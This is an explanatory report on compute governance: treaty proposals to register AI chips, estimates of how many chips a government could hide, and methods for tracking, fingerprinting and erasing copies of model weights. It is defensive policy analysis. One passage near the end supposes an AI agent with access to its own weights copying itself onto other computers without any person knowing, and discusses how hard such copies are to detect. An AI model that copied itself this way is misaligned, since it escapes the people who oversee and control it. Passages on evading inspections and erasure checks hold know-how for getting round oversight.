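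The change doesn't affect owners of H100s, but newer chips often have more memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could keep 16 H200s unregistered under the original definition, but only nine under the new one.

MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried, so the true figures could be quite different. The cost still may not deter a government, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the hardware for a run above 10^26 FLOP on small unmonitored sites at less than $4 billion.

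The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because people have to set them up and maintain them. Suppose a secret network needs 2,000 workers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18%. With five times as many sites and 10,000 workers, the chance rises to 63%. MIRI thinks that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites and that nobody could be sure of keeping them all secret. This is plausible for a company, though workers in a military program may be much less likely to talk.

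A definition alone can't expose a network that its owner hides. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the study behind the amendment, recommends combining the thresholds with chip tracking, whistleblower programs and forensic accounting.

### Costs, secrets and research

Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty, the world would miss out on better AI, and companies and their investors would lose money. But they note that people could at least keep using existing models. They also considered having states destroy all AI chips, which would give much more warning of a violation, but decided that this would be too wasteful.

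The treaty's burden on chip owners depends heavily on how well inspectors can check what a chip is doing, because owners would have to switch off any chip that inspectors couldn't check. The agency could avoid some shutdowns by slowing the connections between chips, since training normally needs faster ones than running a finished model does. But this restriction becomes less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections.

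The treaty would restrict even scientists with no interest in superintelligence. The registry would include every supercomputer, even those not used for AI, and a university planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show the agency its code and data. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, and Scher and colleagues want the limits on research to be as narrow as possible. Still, a harmless research run of that size would need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, whose governments may be on bad terms.

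Military and intelligence agencies would have the most to lose from inspections. The draft offers them more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This might persuade governments to sign, but inspections would be lighter at the sites where a government could most easily hide a training run.

Some critics worry that a treaty which tracks researchers and puts AI chips under central control would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting them narrowly by law, using them openly and having several countries share control. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could have more power than any government has now. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon.

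### Limits that have to keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same protection. The registry would then have to include powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible and consider morally wrong.

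Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The agency's director could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days while the council decided whether to keep the change. But each time the cluster threshold fell, some clusters that had been too small to register would have to be registered, and the registry would be incomplete until their owners reported them.

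To keep the limits from falling this far, the draft would ban research into more efficient training, decentralized training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice. Checking that nobody is doing banned research is harder than finding chips, and the chip limits would stay useful only if the research ban mostly worked.

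The draft also focuses on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. AI companies now have models do a growing share of their research, so this assumption is weaker than it was then.

### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also concedes that some of the verification methods may not work. Current policy is far from this treaty, since the voluntary accord that American companies signed in September 2026 doesn't even require them to disclose a training run.

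MIRI proposes preparing the treaty text now, in case leaders change their minds, and starting with less demanding steps. In the staged plan attached to the draft, the two governments would first track chips and publish limited figures. Later they would privately tell each other where their data centers are and give notice of large training runs. They would not ban anything until they had tested the inspection methods together.

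## The AI 2040 proposal and its estimate of hidden chips

MIRI's draft treaty would leave almost no useful hardware outside the registry. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, instead assumes that some chips will stay hidden and asks how much harm they could do. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of a disastrous race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year scenario, but its six authors offer it as a recommendation. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The authors call this policy Plan A. They put the chance that it actually happens at 3 to 15%, as Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*

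### The rules for declared chips

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth signing even for a government that expects the other to cheat. Both would first locate the existing chips and then move them to licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each side's auditors could inspect the other's whitesites, and auditors at the chip factories would check that new chips went to whitesites too.

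All new training would stop during the first year, while companies kept serving customers with their existing models. Each side would fit the other's data centers with devices that check for training. A complete pause makes inspection easier because any training is a violation, so inspectors don't have to measure how large it was. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first set of devices would cost several billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

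Training would resume in 2030 under a rule called total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including how they trained each leading model, but customers' use of the models would stay private. Outside experts could then notice if a model had abilities that its published training didn't explain.

Each government could also deprive the other of its new chips. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to build data centers where the rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its chips before losing them. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It gives both governments a reason to keep the deal, but it doesn't directly affect hidden chips, which have no kill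 switch and aren't in those data centers.

### Where the 98.5% comes from

Alexander reports that the authors expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. But Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each government is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

The search in the scenario begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year it covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators can't locate about 1% of what was sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners had retired some chips. Satellite images later reveal half of this in data centers. To find the other half, the two governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

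These figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the last 0.5% is 1.4 million. They come from a scenario in which the search goes well, so they reflect the authors' hopes rather than a measurement. Five hundred front companies could also hide another 1.4 million if each stayed just under the small-company cutoff of 2,800 H100-equivalents.

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how much China could hide on purpose. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' search are competent. According to a reader who quotes the result in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.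 The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the range, so his 98.5% is closer to a pessimistic estimate of how well the search would work than to a typical one.

A country's share of the missing chips can also be much larger than its share of all chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The world total in that comparison is 20 million, and 1.5% of that is 300,000. If all the missing chips were Chinese, China would be hiding about 11% of its computing power. Alexander writes that the United States could be sure of at least 98.5% of China's chips, but on these figures it could be sure of only about 89%.

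Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips in China make up about twice the share that Alexander expects to remain hidden, which is another reason for caution. Many of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and their owners might well declare them in return for an amnesty. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would already have a large stock of chips that sellers' records place elsewhere.

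Much of the estimate is judgment, since no government is known to have tried to hide AI chips in violation of a treaty. The AI Futures Project says many of its team members had "different intuitions" about covert projects while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. The estimate depends most on how early a government starts to prepare, how well it keeps the secret and how competently the other side searches. Export controls offer some evidence about smugglers, but very little about a state that controls its own police and customs records.

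### What the hidden chips could compute

At 40% utilization, 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. They could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in a little over three months. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The same 1.5% would then be 3 million, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a day.

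So even a very successful search would leave enough hardware to break a simple limit on the size of training runs. Plan A instead has to rely on the hidden project being slow compared with everyone else.

### Why a hidden project would fall behind

AI 2040 treats any single training run as a smaller concern than an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better systems and so speed up the research again. This research requires chips to run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would be six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

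A hidden project would probably be more than ten times smaller than the declared ones. If the next tenfold reduction in size slowed work by the same ratio, the slowdowns would multiply. The table applies this to a process that would take one year at full strength. In the scenario, the step from automated AI research to superintelligence takes roughly that long if nobody slows down.

| Computing power for research | Low end | Best guess | High end |
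|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| One tenth | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| One hundredth | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

Alexander says the authors calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. This is near the low end of the last row and about as long as the deal lasts in the scenario, so the low figure, if right, would leave little time to spare. Most of the uncertainty about the ratio comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, which outsiders can only estimate.

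Meanwhile, the declared projects would keep growing. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, nearly all in licensed sites. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would make up about 1/130 of the world total at the start of 2029 and 1/40,000 five years later. An AI system that a government trained in secret would then be much weaker than the systems in other countries, which could help find it and defend against it.

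This works only if the declared projects improve mainly by using more chips. If they improve by finding better methods, the hidden project gets those methods too, because Plan A requires companies to publish them. One reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion reads, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Regulators would therefore hold back research into more efficient training while letting data centers grow, and would steer companies toward methods that help only at a very large scale.

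It isn't clear that regulators could do this. Publication might slow research a little, since a company gains less from an idea it has to share. But according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Another commenter thinks regulators couldn't slow progress by more than a factor of two. In this commenter's example, an Indian company publishes too little about a new technique, and rivals copy it within weeks, while the American regulator is still exchanging letters about it. Each such technique could also reach the hidden project.

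One reader objects that 1.5 million H100-equivalents may be plenty in absolute terms. By one estimate, a human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100. A hidden project with a method as efficient as the brain could therefore run more than a million brain-sized systems. The reply was that Plan A restricts research into methods for this reason. The reader then asked what would stop the hidden project's own researchers from discovering a forbidden method. Inspections of declared data centers do not prevent that.

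### Starting with someone else's model

The figures in the table assume that the hidden project goes through the whole process itself. It could save most of that time by stealing the weights of a model that declared projects had already trained. In a passage that *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes, the authors advise against publishing the weights of leading models because a covert project could use them. Without a slowdown, they expect only two months between AI that outperforms the top human experts and superintelligence. At one hundredth of the computing power, those two months become about six years by the table's best guess, or two years at the low end.

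In Plan A, the licensed data centers have such slow connections to the outside that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. A hidden project could also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It could do this without stealing the weights if it had enough access to the stronger model as a customer. The AI Futures Project lists finding better ways to limit the gain from distillation as an open research problem. It also concedes that Plan A depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent weight theft.

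The date of the deal matters for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The scenario assumes this happens in 2030 and has the two governments sign the deal in 2029. If it happens by the end of 2028 instead, a government could copy a model capable of automated research before any inspectors were in place to stop it.

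### If the declared world stopped building AI

Some critics would prefer a complete halt, which AI 2040 calls Plan S and says might be better than its own plan. One commenter on the announcement proposes that governments also destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry would then take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the deal much less dangerous.

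A reply to this proposal argues that hidden chips would matter more in such a world. A covert project with 100,000 hidden chips gains little under Plan A, because everyone else has so much more, but it can overtake them if they stop advancing. The reply describes a scenario in 2040 in which negotiations over restarting AI are making no progress and a secret project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. That project might be a few years from automating its research, and superintelligence could follow within a few more.

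The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories thinks a secretly built AI would be more dangerous under Plan A than in a world without an advanced AI industry. To do much, the AI would need robots, weapons and more chips, and without that industry, other governments would see it building them. Under Plan A, those things already exist in enormous numbers. A government with the smartest AI could use it to plan the capture of a few percent of the declared clusters and then run its AI on them, with a large robot workforce already available. According to the reply, it isn't obvious which side is right.

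The declared machines seem to give an advantage to the countries that keep the rules, as long as the machines are protected well enough that nobody can take them over. If a clever enough attacker can, each new data center adds to the computing power a hidden project could gain.

Building so many declared chips carries a second risk, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed and the data centers survived, companies could immediately use all of them to race for superintelligence. To prevent this, the plan calls for destroying the chips built since the deal began. But that would make hidden chips important again. If the world's declared stock fell from 60 billion H100-equivalents to about 200 million, a secret stock of 1.5 million would rise from one part in 40,000 of the declared stock to about one in 130.

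### Whether anyone would try

Hiding a project makes sense only if a government expects to gain from it. The same commenter doubts that either the United States or China would try, because governments willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of superintelligence. The commenter also thinks nobody else could hide 100,000 chips.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each government would gain power from having an AI somewhat more capable than the rules allow, whatever the rules are. If both were more afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to go a little above it. The first commenter replied that countries sometimes honor their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. A government may well sign an agreement out of fear, but fear alone doesn't remove the temptation to have a small secret program in case the other side has one.

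The risk of being caught may be a better deterrent. The commenter thinks spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. At 70%, a government that cared only about the expected result would cheat only if the gain from success was more than 2.3 times the loss from exposure. Few secret projects would meet that condition, since exposure could mean war with a nuclear power. But a government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world might still think the gain was large enough.

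The 70% is one person's guess, and American intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. But a slow project gives spies many chances to find it. An 11% chance of exposure each year adds up to about 70% over ten years. AI 2040 also expects new tools to help, above all reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can search private records without revealing them. In its scenario, these tools make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Neither tool is ready, and AI 2040 acknowledges that lie detectors have drawbacks.

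Hidden chips also wear out. The commenter estimates that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, only about 160,000 of 1.5 million would still work after ten years. The hidden project could store some chips as spares, but then it would start with less computing power. It couldn't easily buy replacements while auditors were watching every factory. A project that needed more than a decade would therefore be weakest when it was supposed to succeed, unless its researchers had found far more efficient methods by then.

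AI 2040 considers it overwhelmingly likely that a Chinese covert project would fail if inspectors do their work competently. It argues that leading AI companies already have several secret AI projects, so a small hidden one under Plan A would still be an improvement. Its greater concern is that a harmful AI design could get through all the official safeguards, even if the registry was complete.

### The surveillance objection

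In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that tracking every powerful chip need not create the surveillance state some people fear, because the rules would apply to specialized AI chips, which few people own, and could leave phones and home computers alone. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and doesn't believe it could do so secretly. The largest decentralized training run so far was only about 0.1% of the size of a leading model's, and it used specialized AI chips.

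This is a good answer for today's hardware, but the progress that would keep forcing MIRI's limits down could also one day put a dangerous model within reach of a university laboratory. Alexander writes in his introduction to the plan that stopping this trend entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A is meant to finish before the trend gets that far.

The plan would also introduce monitoring unrelated to home computers. Researchers would have to publish nearly all their work, and guards would search people at the licensed sites. As AI sped up economic growth, governments would confine the fastest-growing industries to special zones under heavy international inspection, to prevent anyone from using them to make weapons. Most people would never enter these zones, but inspectors would have powers over much more than chips.

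### Whether the tools are ready

The founders of Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, argue that current tools could not support a deal between the United States and China. Alexander partly agrees, writing that the monitoring technology for licensed sites would take one to two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organizations that are building it, so he may be more hopeful about it than most. The pause on training is meant to cover this period, because checking that nobody is training requires simpler equipment than checking how they train. AI 2040 acknowledges that Plan A would be slower, riskier and more expensive if the technology took longer.

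Even with better sensors, governments would still have to decide what to do about a suspicious finding. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how governments would see each other's computing but giving no procedure for making decisions about it. This gap is especially serious for hidden chips, because the estimate of 0.1 to 1.4% covers what China could divert without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. In many cases, American officials might have strong suspicions but no proof. They would have to choose between ignoring a possible secret project and ending a deal that was otherwise working, and the Chinese government would know how reluctant they were to end it.

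## Registering models and their running copies

Even a government that had located every AI chip in the world wouldn't know how many copies of a given model existed. A chip registry can be checked against the number of chips that factories produced, but there is no comparable count for model copies, because anyone with the weights can duplicate them on an ordinary computer. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 1,000 GB takes about 13 minutes.

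A stored copy can sit on a drive in a drawer and use no electricity. A running copy needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights, so it occupies hardware that an inspector might find. A registry of running copies is therefore somewhat easier to check than one of stored copies, but anyone with a stored copy and suitable hardware can start running it within minutes.

### What the publisher of an open model can count

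In November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked first among downloadable models in a comparison of AI agents, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Moonshot can see how many downloads Hugging Face records, but a recorded download isn't necessarily a copy. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for particular files, by default a small settings file, and includes requests that only ask about the file without fetching it. A program that checks for updates every morning could therefore add 30 downloads a month without copying anything, while somebody who fetched only the weights might add none. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025)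 reports that an earlier Moonshot model had more than 400,000 downloads in a month, but this figure alone doesn't show how many complete copies people made.

The standard figures also count a user who downloads a model five times as five downloads. For an extra fee, publishers can get a log of every request, with the country and a scrambled version of the user's account or internet address, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Moonshot could use such a log to estimate how many different users downloaded the model and in which countries. The all-time totals aren't very dependable either. A user who tracks them reports in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that some have gone down, which a true count of past downloads couldn't do.

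Moonshot has almost no way to track the file once someone has downloaded it. A company can download it once and install it on a thousand servers. The license lets people alter the model and pass it on. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, only companies that offer the model to others as a service and earn more than $20 million a year have to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore know its largest commercial hosts that follow the license. The license for the previous model, Kimi K3, exempts internal use from these conditions, so a bank or an army could run that model for its own staff without telling anyone.

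Copies also appear under other names. One Hugging Face user's repository, "aura-v1", contains Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* and a note marking the repository as a duplicate of Moonshot's original. Another user's repository, "Open", contains Moonshot's *Kimi-K2.5 Deployment Guide* and a similar note. The notes make these two easy to trace, but someone who re-uploaded the files under a new name could leave the note out.

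### Naming one exact file

To register a copy of a model, an authority first needs a way to identify the model. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, which Shavit's scheme also uses to identify snapshots of the weights. Two different files practically never have the same hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one.

A hash works well for checking that a registry entry is correct. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which a protected computer hashes the model's weights when it starts and refers to that hash when it signs records of later work. A customer or inspector who knows the expected hash can then confirm exactly which model produced an answer.

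The same precision makes hashes poor at finding altered copies. Changing one weight out of a trillion would give a copy a new hash without noticeably affecting its answers. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new data) and compression (storing each weight with fewer bits) also change the hash. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists two official versions of one Moonshot model, a 16-bit version of about 2 TB and a 4-bit version of 594 GB. They behave much alike but have unrelated hashes. A registry could list both, but it couldn't list in advance every version that users might make.

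### Recognizing an altered copy

In research on copied models, a "fingerprint" usually means a trait that survives changes to the file, though engineers sometimes use the word for a hash. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for methods of verifying a model's identity or origin. Most of this work aims to help companies prove that a competitor has copied their model, and an authority could use the same methods.

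*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires querying the models. The tester gives the same random snippets of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also compares the suspect with several of them. For example, the suspect might agree with the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 snippets and with the most similar unrelated model on 450, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

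The test found 80 to 90% of the derived models among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many. Nikolić and colleagues also mostly assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin, and they warn that heavy retraining could remove a derived model's resemblance to the original.

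The share of flagged models that are true matches would probably fall in a broad search, because most of the models searched would be unrelated to the one an authority was looking for. Suppose a test detects 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 public models derive from a banned one, the test flags 85 of them along with 495 unrelated models. Investigators would need a second, more precise test for all 580.

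An inspector who can get the weights can use better tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how likely two models' similarity would be if separate training runs had produced them. The method worked on 21 models of the same design whose ancestry was public. *SELF* (2025) calculates a distance between two sets of weights and classifies the models as related if it is below 24. Six fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B all scored below 13, while two older measures missed some of them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares the models' internal computations and reports a similarity close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned version tested.

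These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. A method that misses one relative in ten would still recognize six out of six about 53% of the time.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased one older kind of planted fingerprint and made another unreliable. KinGuard's own fingerprint remained detectable nearly 100% of the time after the researchers merged the model with another one. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and most survived fine-tuning. In both papers, the researchers were testing their own new method. These methods may turn out to be weaker than they look, since some older ones did badly once other people tested them. A planted fingerprint also can't identify copies that people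 downloaded before it was added.

All these methods need access to the suspect model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting into methods that need the model's weights and methods that need only its answers to questions. An authority could question every public AI service and might well find unregistered copies. But it could get neither weights nor answers from a copy on a private network, so finding nothing would not be evidence that no private copies exist.

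### The hardware for one copy

An inspector looking for instances has to know how small the hardware could be. The memory that the weights need is

gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1,000 GB. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so they can hold the model with 280 GB left over for the text it is working on. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 16 H800s as a working setup for a model of this kind. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same amount of memory. MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest proposal, would require registration only for clusters above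 16 H100s, so the owner of a copy running on 16 wouldn't have to declare anything.

The largest open models don't fit within MIRI's later memory limit for unregistered chips. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3 as 1.56 TB, even though Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists its weights as already mostly 4-bit. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page describes running it on 16 H200s, which have enough memory for it, but the owner would have to register those chips under the limit.

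The memory limit wouldn't catch a smaller model, though. The 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, needs about 640 GB of memory, according to Discoverer. That fits easily in a single server with eight H200s, which is below both of the treaty's limits.

A patient user can run a trillion-parameter model without AI chips. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) shows how to do it on four desktop computers. heise's *AI Cluster* describes a similar setup with four Apple computers, which together cost almost 47,000 euros and used about 500 watts at their peak. A site with 100 H100s uses 200 times as much power and is already nearly impossible to find by satellite.

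Chips still limit how many copies can run at once. If 50,000 H100s were unaccounted for and each copy needed 16 of them, their owners could run at most 3,125 copies. Each copy also does a limited amount of work. The 16 H200s running Kimi K3 produced about 147 tokens a second while answering 54 requests at once, or roughly 13 million tokens a day. A government could therefore rely mostly on counting chips if it were worried about a million AI workers, but not if it were worried about what a single copy might help someone do, such as design a biological weapon.

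Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments would also need more invasive measures to control the running of models.

### Registries of models and identifiers for agents

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep registries of AI models, and discusses which models should qualify and what an entry should contain. Such a registry describes each model once, so the entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro could be accurate whether ten copies were running or ten thousand. The EU's and China's lists also cover models or services rather than copies.

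Registering each running copy would require a different kind of identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances, which can be as small as one chat session. They compare these to an airplane's identifier, which also leads to information about other planes of the same type. A bank dealing with an AI agent could look up which system it was and perhaps who was responsible for it. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most clearly justified where an AI system can have large effects, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

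An identifier can work without a complete list of instances. With 54 conversations on one set of chips, a list of sessions would change before any inspector could check it against what was running. A bank can do without such a list if it refuses agents that can't identify themselves, much as a garage can refuse to service a car without license plates.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists several open questions, including how businesses could enforce the use of identifiers, when an identifier should reveal the user, and whether anyone should keep a registry of certain agents. It notes that identifiers would need cryptography, since an agent could otherwise give another agent's identifier. One possible way to enforce their use is to give agents separate channels from the ones people use. Attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

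If most banks, cloud providers and shops refused unidentified agents, an unregistered instance would have a harder time renting computers or moving money. It could still write software or analyze documents for its owner, who could use the results under their own name. It might also pass as a person on some websites. Records of refused agents could give investigators a few leads, but an instance that never contacted a participating service wouldn't appear in them.

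### Proving that a device has erased its copy

If a company agrees to delete a model, an inspector can ask for a proof of secure erasure, a procedure meant to show that a device has overwritten its memory. In a simple version, the inspector fills the device with random data and then asks for pieces of that data back.

A machine with 1,280 GB of storage that is secretly keeping a 1,000 GB model has room for only 280 GB of the random data, about 22%. Random data can't be compressed to fit. If the inspector asks for ten long pieces from random places, the chance that the machine still has all ten is 0.22^10, or less than one in a million. The inspector must know how much storage the machine really has, because a hidden drive could hold the model.

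The machine could also pass the test if another computer stored the random data and supplied the answers. According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), researchers commonly assume that the device gets no such help. One exception, SPEED, times the device's replies to check that it is close to the inspector, much like the location checks for chips. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues designed three procedures and proved them secure even with an outside helper, provided the connection to the helper is relatively slow.

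Even a perfect proof of erasure would cover only one device. The company could have copied the weights to another drive the day before, and the erased device would produce the same responses. Inspectors who watch a state destroy ten missiles know that it has ten fewer, but they can't learn how many other copies of a model exist by watching a company erase ten of them.

### Stolen weights and models that copy themselves

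A theft of model weights can be hard to notice because copying leaves the original in place. Stolen plutonium may show up as a shortfall at the next measurement, but after weights are copied, the owner's inventory is still complete and every hash still matches. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of unusually large transfers or an employee who discloses the theft. Sometimes the first sign may be a suspiciously similar model on sale, which a provenance test could then help identify.

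A thief won't register a stolen copy, and the owner may also keep quiet about the theft, because reporting it might lose the company customers or lead to an investigation. A registry could require owners to report suspected thefts, but they could report only the ones they noticed.

An AI agent with access to its own weights and a second computer could, in principle, also copy itself. There might then be no person who knew about the copy and could declare it. If the agent copied itself onto computers that already existed, there might also be no builders or suppliers to report it.

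Such a copy would still need as much memory as any other. The hardware's owner might notice an unexplained bill or a slower server. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities and watches for unexplained use would have a fair chance of noticing a copy that occupied 16 AI chips for weeks. Finding one that ran briefly, or on a neglected private server, would be much harder.

### Weights that never left a few secured sites

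Copies are much easier to account for when the developer has never released the model. The developer can keep a record of every device that has held the weights since training began, and inspectors can check that record against the machines. If the record is complete and no copy has leaked or been stolen, the registry of copies is complete too. Inspectors therefore only have to check a few buildings.

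As in Plan A, guards could search people for storage devices, and slow connections could keep the weights from leaving. The connections can be slow because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Kimi K3 produced 147 tokens a second on 16 H200s, which at about four bytes per token requires only about 5 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending out the model's 1.56 TB of weights would take about 80 years. A site with a thousand such groups of chips would need about 5 megabits per second for its answers, and the weights could leave in about a month if they took up the whole connection. A large site would therefore also have to check what the outgoing data contained.

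The developer could then make a fairly strong statement, for example that the weights had been only on 400 listed machines at three sites and that inspectors had found no sign of a leak. The statement would have to cover the whole period since training began. If the developer had stored the weights on an ordinary office network for the first six months, later security couldn't rule out that somebody had copied them then. The statement also wouldn't cover a different model trained on this one's answers.

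A claim that no copy of a model has escaped becomes more doubtful over time. Suppose each of three sites has a 1% chance per year of a theft that nobody notices. After five years, the chance that no copy has escaped is 0.99^15, or 86%. A careful new inventory can sometimes resolve an old doubt about chips, because the missing chips may turn up. But finding all 400 machines in place would not show whether somebody copied the weights in the second year.

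A developer that no longer needed the model could stop the risk from growing by erasing every copy. Proofs of erasure would be far more useful here than for an open model, because the inspectors would have a list of every machine to test. They would also have to account for backup drives, including any that the developer had already thrown away.
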